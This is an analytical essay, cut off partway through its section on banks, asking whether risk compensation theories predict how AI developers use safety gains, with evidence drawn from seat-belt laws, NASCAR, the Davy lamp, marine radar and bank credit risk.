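# Whether risk compensation theory predicts how AI developers use safety gains

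## Three theories of what happens to a safety gain

Suppose an AI company finds a training method that makes its chatbot half as likely to give users dangerous instructions. The company can apply the method to the chatbot it already sells and keep the lower risk, or use it to release a more capable model it would otherwise have held back.

Researchers who study accidents have argued about choices like this one for half a century, mostly in connection with cars. They call it risk compensation when a safety improvement causes people to behave more riskily, which offsets part, all or more than all of the protection. The effect is measured against the safety gain, which is the fall in expected harm that the improvement would bring if nobody changed their behaviour. Engineers can often estimate this gain from tests, but people's response to it is harder to predict, and three theories give different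 answers. Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that drivers choose to take more risk when the expected harm from taking it falls. Gerald Wilde, a psychologist at Queen's University in Canada, compared people to a thermostat that brings risk back to a chosen setting. James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, thought that managers in organizations were inclined to use spare protection to increase output until an accident frightened them.

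### Peltzman: safety makes risk cheaper

Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) credit the idea to Lave and Weber (1970), and credit Peltzman (1975) with rigorously applying it to the safety rules the US government imposed on cars in the 1960s. In *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment*, Keeler (1993) places the argument within consumer theory, the branch of economics that deals with how people respond to prices.

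Peltzman's argument is that drivers weigh what they gain from driving fast or carelessly, such as time, enjoyment and sometimes income, against the injury they risk. That expected injury is the chance of a crash multiplied by how badly a crash would hurt them. A seat belt reduces the harm from a crash without changing the chance of one at a given speed. Each extra mile per hour therefore adds less expected injury than before, so a driver who had been balancing speed against injury will go somewhat faster, until any further increase is again not worth the risk. According to *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977), Peltzman described this using a "demand for risk" and a "driving intensity" that depends on the wish to earn more and on what the driver expects to lose in a crash. If the argument is right, belted drivers crash more often but are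 hurt less in each crash, while pedestrians face more crashes with no added protection.

How much of the safety gain remains depends on how much more risk drivers take when risky driving becomes less harmful. Suppose a device halves the harm from each unit of risky driving. If drivers don't change their behavior, total harm falls from 100 to 50. If they take 50% more risk, it falls only to 75. If they double their risk-taking, it stays at 100, and if they triple it, harm rises to 150. Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, expected a rational driver of this kind to take part of the improvement as saved time and part as safety. That is the natural guess, but the economic argument alone doesn't guarantee it, because it predicts only that drivers will take more risk, and how much more has to be measured.

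Peltzman came to much the same view. In a later interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he said that his critics accept the offsetting response and dispute only its size in particular cases. He called his 1975 paper, *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, which had found a complete offset for driver deaths, "a primitive piece of work". But he still argued that people go on wanting to do what a regulation stops them from doing. In 1975 he had thought it plausible that the rules cut the real cost of an accident by more than the market would have, and that drivers responded for that reason.

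Evans doubted that drivers make this kind of calculation. He observed that people amble to their cars, and he found it hard to picture a drunk driver speeding to get home at 1:42 a.m. instead of 1:45. He made an exception for an employer who pays a driver by the hour and can easily value the time. An AI company is more like that employer than like an ordinary driver, so his objection is much weaker here.

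Another of Evans's points applies better to AI developers. He found no measurable response to safety changes that road users cannot see, such as protective beams inside car doors. He also found little response to highly visible changes that make a crash less deadly without making it less likely. Peltzman's mechanism works only if the person choosing to take a risk notices that taking it has become less dangerous, and people seem to notice a lower chance of crashing much more readily than a milder crash. This counts against Peltzman's most famous example, the seat belt, because it makes crashes less deadly but not less likely.

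### Wilde: people return to a target level of risk

Wilde (1982), in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, made the stronger claim that the accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk a population is willing to accept. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) explains the mechanism. People have a target level of risk, based on what they expect to gain and lose from safe and risky behaviour, and they compare it with the risk they perceive. If the road feels safer than they require, they speed up or pay less attention, and if it feels more dangerous, they take more care. Everyone's adjustments together produce the year's accidents, which in turn shape how dangerous people think the roads are.

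Wilde's theory treats risk like the temperature in a heated house. A slow boiler or an insensitive thermometer makes the temperature swing, but over time the average matches the thermostat setting. The exception is a thermometer that always reads too high or too low, which corresponds to people who consistently misjudge a danger. The theory therefore implies that people will eventually offset the whole benefit of any measure that leaves their target level of risk unchanged. Measures that lower the target, such as rewards for accident-free work, should bring lasting improvement. If the theory applies to AI companies, a better content filter would bring no lasting safety gain, but a change that made accidents more costly to the company might.

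The Encyclopaedia opens with the example of a cigarette that causes half as many deaths per cigarette smoked. If smokers were limiting themselves only out of concern for their health, they will smoke twice as many, and each smoker's risk of death will stay the same. Fewer people will quit and more will start, so deaths from smoking will rise. People will then cut back on other unhealthy habits, and the overall death rate from how people live will barely change. Wilde's claim is about harm per hour of exposure or per head of population, so it allows each cigarette, or each kilometre of road, to become much safer.

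The Encyclopaedia describes the target as the level of risk at which people think they get the most overall benefit from their travel, which sounds much like Peltzman's theory. On that reading, homeostasis is Peltzman's theory with the added assumption that people want the same total amount of risk even when risk-taking becomes less harmful. In the arithmetic above, this holds only if drivers exactly double their risk-taking when the harm is halved, and nothing in Peltzman's theory makes that response typical.

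The evidence weighs against the assumption that people keep risk at a constant target. Evans set out 24 comparisons between the safety change that engineers would expect and the change that occurred. A constant target would mean no change in any of them, but they range from larger improvements than expected to outright reversals. Deaths per mile on some rural American roads were more than 800% higher than on urban interstates, and the national rate was more than 900% higher in 1921 than in 1988. Measuring deaths per hour instead narrows some of these gaps but cannot close them. Evans compared the debate over the theory to one about a flat earth, and his serious objection was that its defenders responded to mounting refutations by retreating towards claims that no observation could test. Hoyes and colleagues, in *Risk homeostasis theory*, did report support from a simulation in which people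 overcompensated on specific driving behaviours. But the theory requires total risk to return to the target, and overcompensation on some behaviours does not establish that.

Homeostasis therefore looks wrong as a general law about drivers. It may still describe some organizations, since a company, unlike most drivers, can write down its target level of risk and check new products against it.

### Reason: organizations spend protection on output

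Peltzman and Wilde both describe a person who feels the risk and chooses how much of it to take. Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, instead examined disasters that began with decisions by managers and designers, using cases such as Chernobyl and the Zeebrugge ferry. He wrote that every organization divides limited money, people and time between production and safety. The two goals are compatible in the long term, but they conflict in the short term, and production then tends to get priority.

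Reason gave two main grounds for this. First, money spent on production has a fairly certain result, but money spent on safety may buy nothing visible, because accidents depend so much on chance. Second, managers get quick, clear and often pleasant feedback on production. Feedback on safety is mostly negative, intermittent and often deceptive, and may get their attention only after a major accident. Managers can also explain away bad news by blaming careless operators and pointing to the safety devices and procedures already in place, so existing safeguards can become a reason for doing nothing more.

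The later version of the theory, in Reason (2008), *In Search of Safety*, adds an account of how an organization's safety changes over time. A vulnerable organization is more likely to suffer an accident or a frightening near miss, after which fear and pressure from regulators and the public push it to strengthen its protection. The improvement is often short-lived. "Managers forget to be afraid", as Reason put it, and redirect resources to production, so the organization drifts back towards danger. An organization with a strong safety culture can resist this drift, but Reason thought those without one are carried along by these pressures.

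In this cycle, a new safeguard first makes incidents rarer. People see this as spare safety margin and use some of it up at the next tight deadline or budget round, without anyone having to decide to accept more danger. *Achieving a safe culture* (Reason, 1998) explains why a lack of incidents is misleading. People expect safe outcomes, so they pay little attention to them and assume that accidents will continue not to happen if they carry on as before. Layers of protection make this worse by keeping staff at a distance from the hazard, whereas a miner can see that the mine is dangerous. The paper also distinguishes accidents in which the person who slips is often the one who gets hurt from organizational accidents, which can devastate people who had no part in them.

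Reason gave no figure for the offset. His account implies that it should be small just after an accident and grow as memories fade, so the timing of any measurement matters. Dekker, a critic of the account, looked at data from a site in Western Australia in *Production and safety are not opposites* and found that safety figures improved as production increased. This is fair evidence against the idea that more output always means less safety, but weaker evidence against Reason, who allowed that the two go together in the long run. The site may simply have been well managed, and a correlation there does not show what happens to a particular safety improvement over the following years.

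The table sets the three theories side by side, with an observation that would count against each.

| Theory | Size of offset | Who offsets | What they must perceive | Evidence against it at an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offsetting | Any size, most naturally partial | Whoever benefits from the risk and pays its price | That risk has become cheaper | Managers know that a safeguard has made a profitable release less risky for the company, and their plans stay the same |
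| Risk homeostasis | Complete in the long run, unless the target moves | Anyone with a target level of risk | A gap between present risk and the target | Risk drops after a new safeguard and stays down for years, with incentives unchanged |
| Protection versus production | Grows during quiet periods, shrinks after accidents | Managers who divide up money, staff and time | Pressure to produce, and an absence of accidents | Years pass without an accident, and the company keeps its safety staff and testing time despite strong pressure to ship |

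All three theories can explain why a company releases a bolder product soon after getting a new safeguard. Telling them apart requires a longer record that shows whether the company's response brings risk all the way back to its old level, whether the response grows over time, and what makes it reverse.

### Measuring the offset

The offset fraction puts a number on how much protection people give back:

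offset fraction = 1 − (actual fall in harm ÷ safety gain)

Suppose a device is expected to cut injuries in a fleet of cars from 100 a year to 60, but cuts them only to 80. The safety gain is 40 and the actual fall is 20, so the offset is 1 − 20/40, or 50%. If injuries had stayed at 100, the offset would be 100%. If they had risen to 110, it would be 125%. If they had fallen to 50, it would be −25%, meaning that drivers became more careful once they had the device.

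Evans used the same measure with the sign reversed. In his equation, the actual safety change equals (1 + f) times the expected change, so an offset of 50% is an f of −0.5. He described an experiment, run with Herman, that shows how the measure works without injury data. Drivers in a stationary car judged the last moment at which they would cross in front of an oncoming car. Giving their car more acceleration added 0.50 seconds to the physical safety margin, but the drivers responded by accepting gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, which offset 74% of the improvement.

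Evans disliked the phrase "risk compensation" because it names a cause before anyone has shown one. The same caution applies to the offset fraction, since a safety gain can fall short for reasons unrelated to behaviour. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a 2026 paper from MIT, describes how a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed in the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature broke off in 1966 and blocked the flow of coolant, partly melting the core. The designers had overestimated the safety gain, so a calculation based on their estimate would show a large offset even though nobody had taken more risk because of the zirconium.

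An offset can also take two forms. If the fleet in the example drives 10 million miles a year, the device should cut injuries from 10 per million miles to 6, or from 100 a year to 60. In an intensity offset, each mile becomes riskier. Drivers might go faster, for example, and push the rate back up to 8. In a volume offset, there is more of the activity. Drivers might be as careful as before but cover 13.3 million miles because driving now seems safe enough for longer trips. Both offsets result in 80 injuries a year, but someone who looked only at injuries per mile would miss the volume offset. Similarly, an AI company may stop requiring a software agent to ask before it deletes files or spends money, or it may run ten times as many agents under the old rules. A failure rate per task will reveal only the first of these changes.

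Crowding out differs from the other two theories: a company does less safety work because outsiders have done some of it. For example, a university group might publish a free and very good test for dangerous behaviour in AI models, and a company might respond by cancelling the similar test it was building. The company does less safety work but releases nothing riskier. If harm then falls by less than expected, the shortfall will show up in the offset fraction just as risk compensation would, so an investigator has to look at the company's safety effort as well as its products.

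### From drivers to AI developers

C stands for how capable and how widely deployed an AI system is, and S for how much safety work protects it. Under risk compensation, more S leads a developer to choose more C. C covers both forms of offset, since greater capability can make each use riskier and wider deployment means more uses. Under crowding out, the developer adds less S when outsiders add to it.

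More S leads to more C only if the developer was under binding restraint, meaning that it kept C below the level it would choose if safety were no concern. For example, a company is under binding restraint if it has a finished model and eager buyers but keeps the model in-house for fear of what people might do with it. A good enough safeguard could lead the company to release the model. A company that already ships everything it can build and sell is not under binding restraint, so it is more likely to keep a safety gain as lower risk.

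Most measurements of offsetting come from roads, and AI developers may differ from drivers in four ways. Drivers are usually involved in the crashes they cause, while much of the harm from an AI system may fall on third parties, who don't build, sell or buy it. Developers have rivals who may take their customers if they hold back, and whose mistakes could cause a catastrophe that harms everyone. Customers may prefer AI systems that behave reliably, which would give a developer a commercial reason to keep some of a safety gain. Road crashes are frequent enough to count and learn from, but the worst harms from AI may go unnoticed until it is too late to correct course.

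## Cars: the best-measured case

Researchers have tested risk compensation on drivers more often than on anyone else, because road deaths are frequent and governments count them. They still disagree, mostly about what would have happened without the safety measure. The disagreement dates back to Peltzman's 1975 study of US car safety rules.

### Peltzman's 1975 study

The rules dated from the mid to late 1960s. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, they required a padded dashboard, dual brakes, a seat belt for everyone in the car, a windshield that was hard to break through and a steering column that absorbed some of the force of a crash. Engineering studies implied that about 20% more people would have died each year without such equipment. Peltzman wanted to see whether this effect appeared in the national death figures.

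Peltzman estimated how many people would have died without the rules. He fitted an equation relating annual death rates from 1947 to 1965 to the cost of having an accident, income, alcohol consumption, speed, the share of young drivers and a trend over time. He then used it to predict deaths for 1966 to 1972. Total deaths were about what the equation predicted, because fewer vehicle occupants died than predicted but more pedestrians and motorcyclists did. Peltzman summarized the result as "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (reprinted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). That is an offset of about 100% for all road users together, but a smaller one for vehicle occupants.

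Peltzman's result depends on the prediction, which came from an equation with six explanatory variables and only nineteen yearly figures. If the assumed trend is wrong by 2.5 percentage points a year, the prediction is off by almost a fifth after seven years, about as much as the whole benefit he was looking for. Critics also found errors in his data and reported that the equation failed to predict death rates for years before the rules existed. Motorcyclists were a further problem, because Americans owned far more motorcycles by 1972 and more riders would have died however people drove their cars.

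Leon Robertson, in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, contrasted Peltzman's result with other research, which credited seat belts and the federal design standards with substantially fewer occupant deaths. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found that the rules had reduced deaths considerably, with little or no offsetting. Because the model gives a complete offset on one set of data and almost none on another, it cannot settle how large the effect is. Peltzman's 1975 monograph also made a more modest claim, that the evidence was broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking, which could be true even if the rules saved many lives.

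### Seat-belt laws

American states passed seat-belt laws at different times, so researchers can compare states that had just passed a law with states that had not. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) does this for all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. It examines deaths among people inside cars separately from deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whom a driver's belt cannot protect. If belts make drivers careless, more people outside cars should die as belt use rises.

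Cohen and Einav estimated that each extra percentage point of seat belt use saved about 136 lives a year, and found no statistically significant effect on deaths among people outside cars. They compared each state with itself over time and counted only the changes in belt use that seat belt laws produced. Without these corrections, states with more belt use had more deaths both inside and outside cars, which may be because people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous. A law raised belt use by about 22 percentage points if police could stop a driver just for being unbelted, and by about 11 points if they could fine only drivers they had stopped for something else.

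Cohen and Einav's data alone cannot rule out that a sizeable part of the lives saved by seat belts was offset by extra deaths outside cars. Only about 5,000 people outside cars died each year, compared with 35,000 occupants, so the estimate for them is noisy. When belt use rises by a tenth, one version of the estimate is compatible with anything from a 3% fall to a 2% rise in deaths outside cars. The same increase in belt use cut occupant deaths by about 1.3%.

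Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, replicated Cohen and Einav's study and added 22 years of data, during which 21 states moved from the weaker kind of law to the stricter kind. Strict laws cut occupant deaths by 5% to 9%, and the main estimates again show no rise in deaths outside cars. One of Cohen and Einav's calculations had shown about 9% more of these deaths under strict laws, which they could not explain, but the same calculation on the longer data shows no significant increase. A few secondary estimates do show a significant increase, mostly those that give populous states more weight, so a small offset remains possible.

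Direct observation of drivers supports the same conclusion. When Newfoundland began enforcing a belt law, belt use rose from 16% to 77%. Researchers measured speed, following distance, left turns across traffic and stopping at amber lights, and compared the changes with those in Nova Scotia, which had no such law. The only difference was that Newfoundlanders drove more slowly on expressways. However, a 1994 experiment found that people drove faster and less carefully when belted. Evans reviewed the evidence up to 1991 in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* and estimated the effect of belt laws at between a 10% offset and a 20% bonus. A bonus may occur because fastening a belt reminds people that they might crash.

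Cohen and Einav's results also show how easily a bad forecast can be mistaken for an offset. The federal government expected that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 5,536 lives a year, but Cohen and Einav estimated 1,500 to 3,000. With those figures, the formula for the offset fraction gives 46% to 73%. But Cohen and Einav found that the gap arose because the government inferred belt use from drivers in fatal crashes instead of roadside counts, not because people drove more carelessly.

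Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, think that state-level studies like these can credibly answer a limited range of questions. They reject most of the other research. Crash tests leave out drivers' responses, and police accident reports cover only people who crashed, so the reports cannot show how many crashes a device prevented or caused. The objection to accident reports applies to *The Peltzman Hypothesis Revisited* (Traynor, 1993), which used them to conclude that safer conditions make drivers more aggressive and less attentive. It also applies to some of Evans's work, which compared belted and unbelted people in the same crashed car. But the state-level studies measure deaths per mile, so they would miss any volume offset.

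### Anti-lock brakes in Munich

Anti-lock brakes keep the wheels turning when a driver brakes hard, so the driver can still steer and the car usually stops sooner. Unlike a seat belt, they make a crash less likely, and drivers can feel the difference. One analysis of past German crashes predicted that severe crashes would fall by 10% to 15% if every car had anti-lock brakes.

Drivers who choose anti-lock brakes may be riskier to begin with, so researchers in Munich randomly assigned taxi drivers to cabs with or without them. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes the trial, which used accident records from 1981 to 1983 and data on acceleration, behaviour and attitudes from 1985 and 1986. The cabs with anti-lock brakes had fewer crashes of some types and more of others, with no overall difference. The researchers identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying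 less attention because they felt safer and overestimating how much the brakes would help.

The offset was about 100% when measured by the number of crashes. Evans thought it was smaller when measured by harm, because the extra crashes appeared to be milder than the ones the brakes prevented. The trial was better designed than any of the belt studies because it used random assignment, but one city's taxis have few severe crashes, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

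Other changes that people can see or feel have produced a wide range of responses. Swedish drivers with studded tyres took a curve faster than drivers without them but still kept a larger safety margin, so their extra speed offset only part of the safety gain. A study of 400 painted and 400 unpainted pedestrian crossings found that, after adjusting for how many people used each kind, cars hit about twice as many people on the painted ones. The paint apparently made pedestrians feel safe without making drivers any more careful, which would put the offset well over 100%.

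### Why racing drivers offset more

NASCAR, the leading American stock-car series, offers cleaner data than public roads. The cars are similar, the series dictates the safety equipment, and the drivers rarely race in the wet. Russell Sobel explained in Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007) that he could observe how the same drivers on the same tracks responded when their cars became safer.

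Sobel and Nesbit's *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (2007) found strong evidence that NASCAR drivers partly offset safety improvements by driving more recklessly. Its main estimate, from races between 1972 and 1993, is that a 10% improvement in safety led to about 2% more reckless driving, according to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015). If crashes rise in proportion to recklessness, injuries fall from 100 to about 92 instead of 90, an offset of about 18%. Total injuries still fell, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Microeconomics and Behaviour's *Safer Cars and NASCAR* (2010). The pattern also held for five drivers with long careers, including Richard Petty, so an influx of more reckless newcomers cannot explain all of it.

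A later study by Andrew Maness covered 662 races from 1994 to 2013. According to the blog Sex, Drugs, Economics (2014), he found that a 10% improvement in safety increased recklessness by as much as 3.8%, which by the same arithmetic is an offset of up to 34%. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, found that a major safety regulation led to more accidents on the track and more danger to spectators and pit crews. Ross (2009), in *More Peltzman Effects in NASCAR*, explains that their main interest was the HANS device, a restraint that stops a driver's head from snapping forward in a crash. Other changes in the sport at the time could have contributed to their result, but it fits the other two studies.

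Formula One may have had an even larger offset. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. The drivers responded most strongly to changes in the chance that a crash would kill them. Evans found that ordinary drivers, by contrast, hardly respond to protection that only makes a crash milder.

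One reason may be that racing was far more dangerous. By Evans's own figures, drivers in the Indianapolis 500 had died at about 1,400 times the rate of ordinary drivers per mile. At that rate, more than 30 million people would die on American public roads each year. A better restraint noticeably reduced a racing driver's risk of death, but a commuter's chance of dying on any one trip is so small that the commuter wouldn't notice if it were halved. Evans expected that a commuter would drive very differently in a car full of dynamite set to explode at the slightest impact. Racing drivers also gain a great deal from going slightly faster, while commuters save a minute or two that they may not care about.

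Even with safety equipment, racing drivers still have reasons to be careful. A driver who walks away from a wreck has lost the car and probably the race, which may be why the NASCAR offsets are well short of 100%. Munich's taxi drivers were somewhere in between. They drove for a living and could feel their new brakes working at every hard stop.

### Do drivers return to a fixed level of risk?

A partial offset fits Peltzman's theory but not Wilde's, which predicts that risk will return to its old level unless people change how much risk they accept. Wilde pointed to Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Road deaths fell sharply and then returned to their earlier level within about two years. In his view, drivers felt less safe after the switch and took more care until they got used to it. Something similar happened when Iceland switched.

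These cases suggest that people drive more carefully when the roads seem dangerous. But switching sides of the road gives drivers no lasting protection, so almost any theory would predict a return to the old death rate once the novelty wore off. A proper test needs a lasting change in protection, which seat-belt laws provide. Risk homeostasis predicts that the benefit of belts will fade as drivers adjust, because belts don't change how much risk people are willing to accept. Anderson and colleagues found that the benefit grew instead, with strict laws cutting occupant deaths per mile by about 5% in their first year and by more than 8% after four years or more.

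The Munich trial is better evidence for Wilde. Researchers designed it to test his prediction that anti-lock brakes would not reduce accidents, and the total number of crashes matched it. A 1994 driving-simulator experiment also partly supports him. Higher speed limits and lower fines made people drive faster without changing how often they crashed, while making accidents more costly reduced crashes without changing speeds. This matches Wilde's view that incentives matter more than rules about particular behaviours. However, Maheshri and Winston argue that an experiment without real danger cannot reproduce the trade-offs drivers make on the road.

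Evans based his rebuttal mainly on the huge differences in accident rates between roads and between decades, but he added that risk also varies greatly within a single trip. Drivers know that intersections are more dangerous than the road between them, but they can't make the two equally safe, just as a pilot can't make landing as safe as cruising. Brian O'Neill and Allan Williams, of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, also rejected the theory, citing the long decline in road deaths.

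Wilde replied that deaths per mile are the wrong measure for a theory about deaths per hour or per inhabitant, because people can use up the benefit of a safer road by driving more. Part of the American record fits his argument, because deaths per inhabitant were about as high in the 1970s as in the late 1920s, although each mile had become much safer. But between the 1960s and 2012, deaths per inhabitant fell by more than half. A defender of homeostasis can say that Americans' target level of risk fell too, but that would explain the decline only if someone could measure the target without using the accident figures.

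The road evidence therefore supports Peltzman's mechanism better than his original estimate, and gives little support to the idea that drivers aim for a fixed level of risk. Drivers usually offset only part of a safety gain by taking more risk, and they offset more when they benefit from speed and notice the protection. Like a racing driver, an AI company can gain a lot from moving faster, but it may find it much harder to tell how much a safeguard has reduced the danger.

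## Mines, ships and banks: organizations that turned safety into output

Unlike drivers, the people who decide how a firm uses a safety gain may not face the danger themselves. Mine owners, shipping lines and banks each acquired a tool that made a risky activity safer, and each could profit from using the extra safety. The evidence for banks is statistical, while for mines and ships it consists of historical anecdotes and a few accident counts.

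### The Davy lamp

Coal miners in the early 19th century lit their work with naked flames, which could ignite firedamp, the methane that seeps out of coal. In 1812 an explosion at Felling colliery in north-east England killed 92 men and boys. The chemist Humphry Davy then found that a flame enclosed in fine wire gauze would not ignite the gas outside, and miners began using his lamp in 1816.

The lamp also let owners mine coal that had been too dangerous to reach. In his 1829 *Evidence of J. Buddle before the Select Committee*, the mining engineer John Buddle told the House of Lords that the only earlier substitute for a naked flame was the steel mill, a device that gave little light, exhausted the men who turned it and could cause an explosion. A Davy lamp cost five or six shillings. Sinking a pit could cost more than £30,000, and nobody would insure it, so the owner of an idle, gassy pit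 had good reason to buy lamps and reopen it. Buddle said that many collieries, including some that produced the best coal, would have closed without the lamp.

Buddle believed that the lamp had prevented explosions. But looking back over 34 years, with the lamp in use for a little under half of them, he reckoned that "the loss of life has been nearly about the same", because owners were now working more dangerous mines. If he was right, the offset was close to 100%. It combined a volume offset, because there was more mining, with an intensity offset, because the new workings were gassier.

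*Safety Underground* (James, 2015) gives a more favourable picture of the same coalfield. Deaths per million tons of coal rose steeply until 1815, fell just as steeply, and then declined gradually, except in 1844, when an explosion at Haswell colliery killed 95. Both accounts can be true, because deaths per ton fall if output grows while the number of deaths stays the same. Neither gives deaths per miner, which would show whether the work became safer.

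Owners' decisions may not explain the whole shortfall. Mines were already getting deeper and explosions more common in the late 18th century, according to the Pitt Rivers Museum, so deaths might have kept rising without the lamp. The lamp was also less safe than people thought. Unwin (2018), in *Flammable gas detection in coal mines*, notes that it could cause an explosion in a fast current of gas, that the gauze was easily damaged, and that miners sometimes took it off to light their pipes.

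The owners received the income from the reopened pits while the miners faced the explosions. After the Haswell disaster, the inquest jury ruled the deaths accidental, so the owners did not have to compensate the families.

The offset looks smaller later in the century, when better lamps came into use alongside mechanical ventilation. Murray and Silvestre, in *Small-scale technologies and European coal mine safety, 1850–1900*, found that European coal output grew sevenfold while the risk of a fatal accident fell by 50% to 75% everywhere except Prussia. France had two-thirds more miners at the turn of the century than in 1885, but about as many died in accidents, so each miner's risk had fallen by about 40%. Mines were getting deeper throughout this period. Owners were still using safety improvements to produce more coal, but the extra production no longer cancelled out the whole reduction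 in risk.

### Marine radar

Ships began carrying radar after the Second World War. The rules of navigation required a "moderate speed" in fog, meaning a ship should be able to stop within half the distance its crew could see. Radar let a captain detect other ships much further away, and some sailors thought it should also let them go faster. Robb's *Radar Usage and Speed in Fog* recounts that Captain F. J. Wylie suggested in 1950 that radar might justify a more liberal interpretation of "moderate speed". The law did not change. In *Puget Sound Navigation Company v. The Ship Dagmar Salen*, the Exchequer Court of Canada blamed both ships for going too fast in fog and treated radar as only an aid to navigation.

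Captains chose their speed under schedules set by their employers. After the liners *Andrea Doria* and *Stockholm* collided off Nantucket in 1956 with their radars working, an engineer with 35 years in the industry described the pressure to arrive on time in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute. Each hour's delay cost a shipping line thousands of dollars in idle dockworkers and missed departures. If a captain blamed fog for arriving late, officials would point to the ships that had arrived on time and ask why he couldn't do the same.

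Several writers concluded that radar had made collisions more common. Phillips (1975), in *The Avoidance of Accidents at Sea*, reported 60 collisions in the English Channel area in the eight years to May 1963 and 94 in the next eight, and thought that radar had encouraged mariners to take more additional risk than it removed. If so, the offset was above 100%. But ships already carried radar in the first period, and the figures are not adjusted for changes in traffic or fog.

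*Human Factors and the Collision Problem* (1969) reported a larger increase, of about thirtyfold in fifteen years, in collisions per day of fog. This is hard to believe, because *The Statistics of Collisions at Sea* (1963) reported 1.2 collisions per foggy day in north-west European waters in 1959 and found that the rate had not been rising significantly. A thirtyfold increase from that rate would mean 36 collisions a day. The 1969 paper counted about 1,700 ships in collisions each year worldwide. At two ships per collision, those waters alone would have reached that total in less than a month of fog.

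The liner engineer also contradicted the idea that radar made ships go faster. He had crossed the Atlantic about 200 times, mostly before radar, and could not remember his ship ever slowing down for fog in the open sea. If fog was not holding liners below full speed, radar could not have made them faster. It could still have made officers less attentive or slower to turn away. In 1956 the British transport minister told Parliament that at least one ship had radar in 11 of 16 recent fog collisions involving large ships, but that excessive speed might have been a factor in only two (Hansard, 1956). He had no comparable figures from before the war.

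Radar probably led some captains to take more risk, but nobody measured the change in speed or established that it raised total harm. In *Collision Avoidance Manoeuvres in Restricted Visibility* (1976), Barratt attributed a significant fall in collisions in poor visibility to a routing scheme later recommended for the Dover Strait and to other measures.

### Rasmussen's drift towards the limit

A ship's captain can take on more danger without ever deciding to. If he keeps to a tight schedule in fog and arrives safely, the company may plan the next voyage on the assumption that he can do it again, and a rival line may try to match his time. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described this kind of gradual shift toward danger in a 1997 paper.

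Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* explains how Rasmussen pictured all the ways of doing a job as points in a space with three boundaries. The organization fails economically if the work crosses the first boundary by costing too much. Staff can't or won't do work that crosses the second by demanding too much effort. Work beyond the third is unsafe. Managers push the work away from the first boundary by asking for more output at lower cost, and workers push it away from the second by finding easier ways to do things. Together these pressures move the work towards the third.

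Organizations can't be sure where the safety boundary is. Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021) describes a second line in Rasmussen's diagram, which marks where people think the boundary is. An organization can therefore cross the real boundary while everyone believes there is still a safety margin. Backup protections make this more likely, because a worker can skip one precaution without any visible result as long as the others hold. An accident happens when several people have each skipped a different precaution, relying on the others to work.

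A mine owner who reopens a gassy pit knows that the lamp made it possible and can weigh the profit against the danger, as in the trade that Peltzman described. Rasmussen's model doesn't require anyone to notice the safety gain or decide to use it. People respond to costs and workload, and a new safeguard lets them drift further before something goes wrong. Reason's account of production and protection doesn't require a deliberate choice either, but Rasmussen's model gives workers' own shortcuts a larger role.

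Drift also makes risk compensation harder to measure. Costs and workload would push an organization towards danger even without a new safeguard, so a rise in risk after a safety improvement may not be a response to the improvement. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces drift in a computer simulation, which shows that the pressures Rasmussen described could cause it, but not how often they do in real organizations.

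Rasmussen preferred making the boundary visible and teaching people to recognize and recover from mistakes near it. He considered adding more margin less reliable because people would adapt to that too.

### Banks that sold their credit risk

Banks traded safety for output more deliberately. A bank that lends to businesses can reduce its risk of losses from defaults by selling some of its loans and buying others, so that it depends less on any one borrower or industry. Its remaining protection is its capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the deposit insurance fund.

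Suppose a bank has $100 million in loans and $10 million in capital, so it fails if it loses more than $10 million. After it spreads its loans more widely, a loss above $8 million is as unlikely as a loss above $10 million used to be. The bank could keep the extra $2 million and be safer, or use it elsewhere and return to its original risk of failure.

In *Risk management, capital structure and lending at banks* (2004), Cebenoyan and Strahan tested what American banks did. A preliminary version from 2000, *Risk Management, Capital Structure and Capital Budgeting in Financial Institutions*, used about 60,000 yearly observations of US banks to compare those that both bought and sold business loans with those that did only one or neither. A bank that does both is more likely to be managing its risk, whereas one that only sells loans may just need cash.

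In the 2000 draft, capital averaged 8.2% of assets at banks that both bought and sold loans and 10.2% at banks that did neither. Business loans, which are riskier than home or consumer loans, made up 12.1% of assets at the first group and 7.7% at the second. Large banks tend to hold less capital, but the differences remained after Cebenoyan and Strahan adjusted for size and for ownership by a larger banking group. From 1989 to 1993, the first group's capital was 1.4 to 1.9 percentage points lower as a share of assets, and its business lending was 3.1 to 4.5 points higher.

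The most important comparison for risk compensation is in the abstract of the 2001 version. Banks active in the loan market had lower risk than other banks with the same size, capital and lending, and that difference is roughly the safety gain. But the active banks' actual capital and lending differed from those of other banks, and Cebenoyan and Strahan concluded that better risk management would probably make more credit available without reducing bank risk. That implies an offset of roughly 100%, although they did not calculate one.

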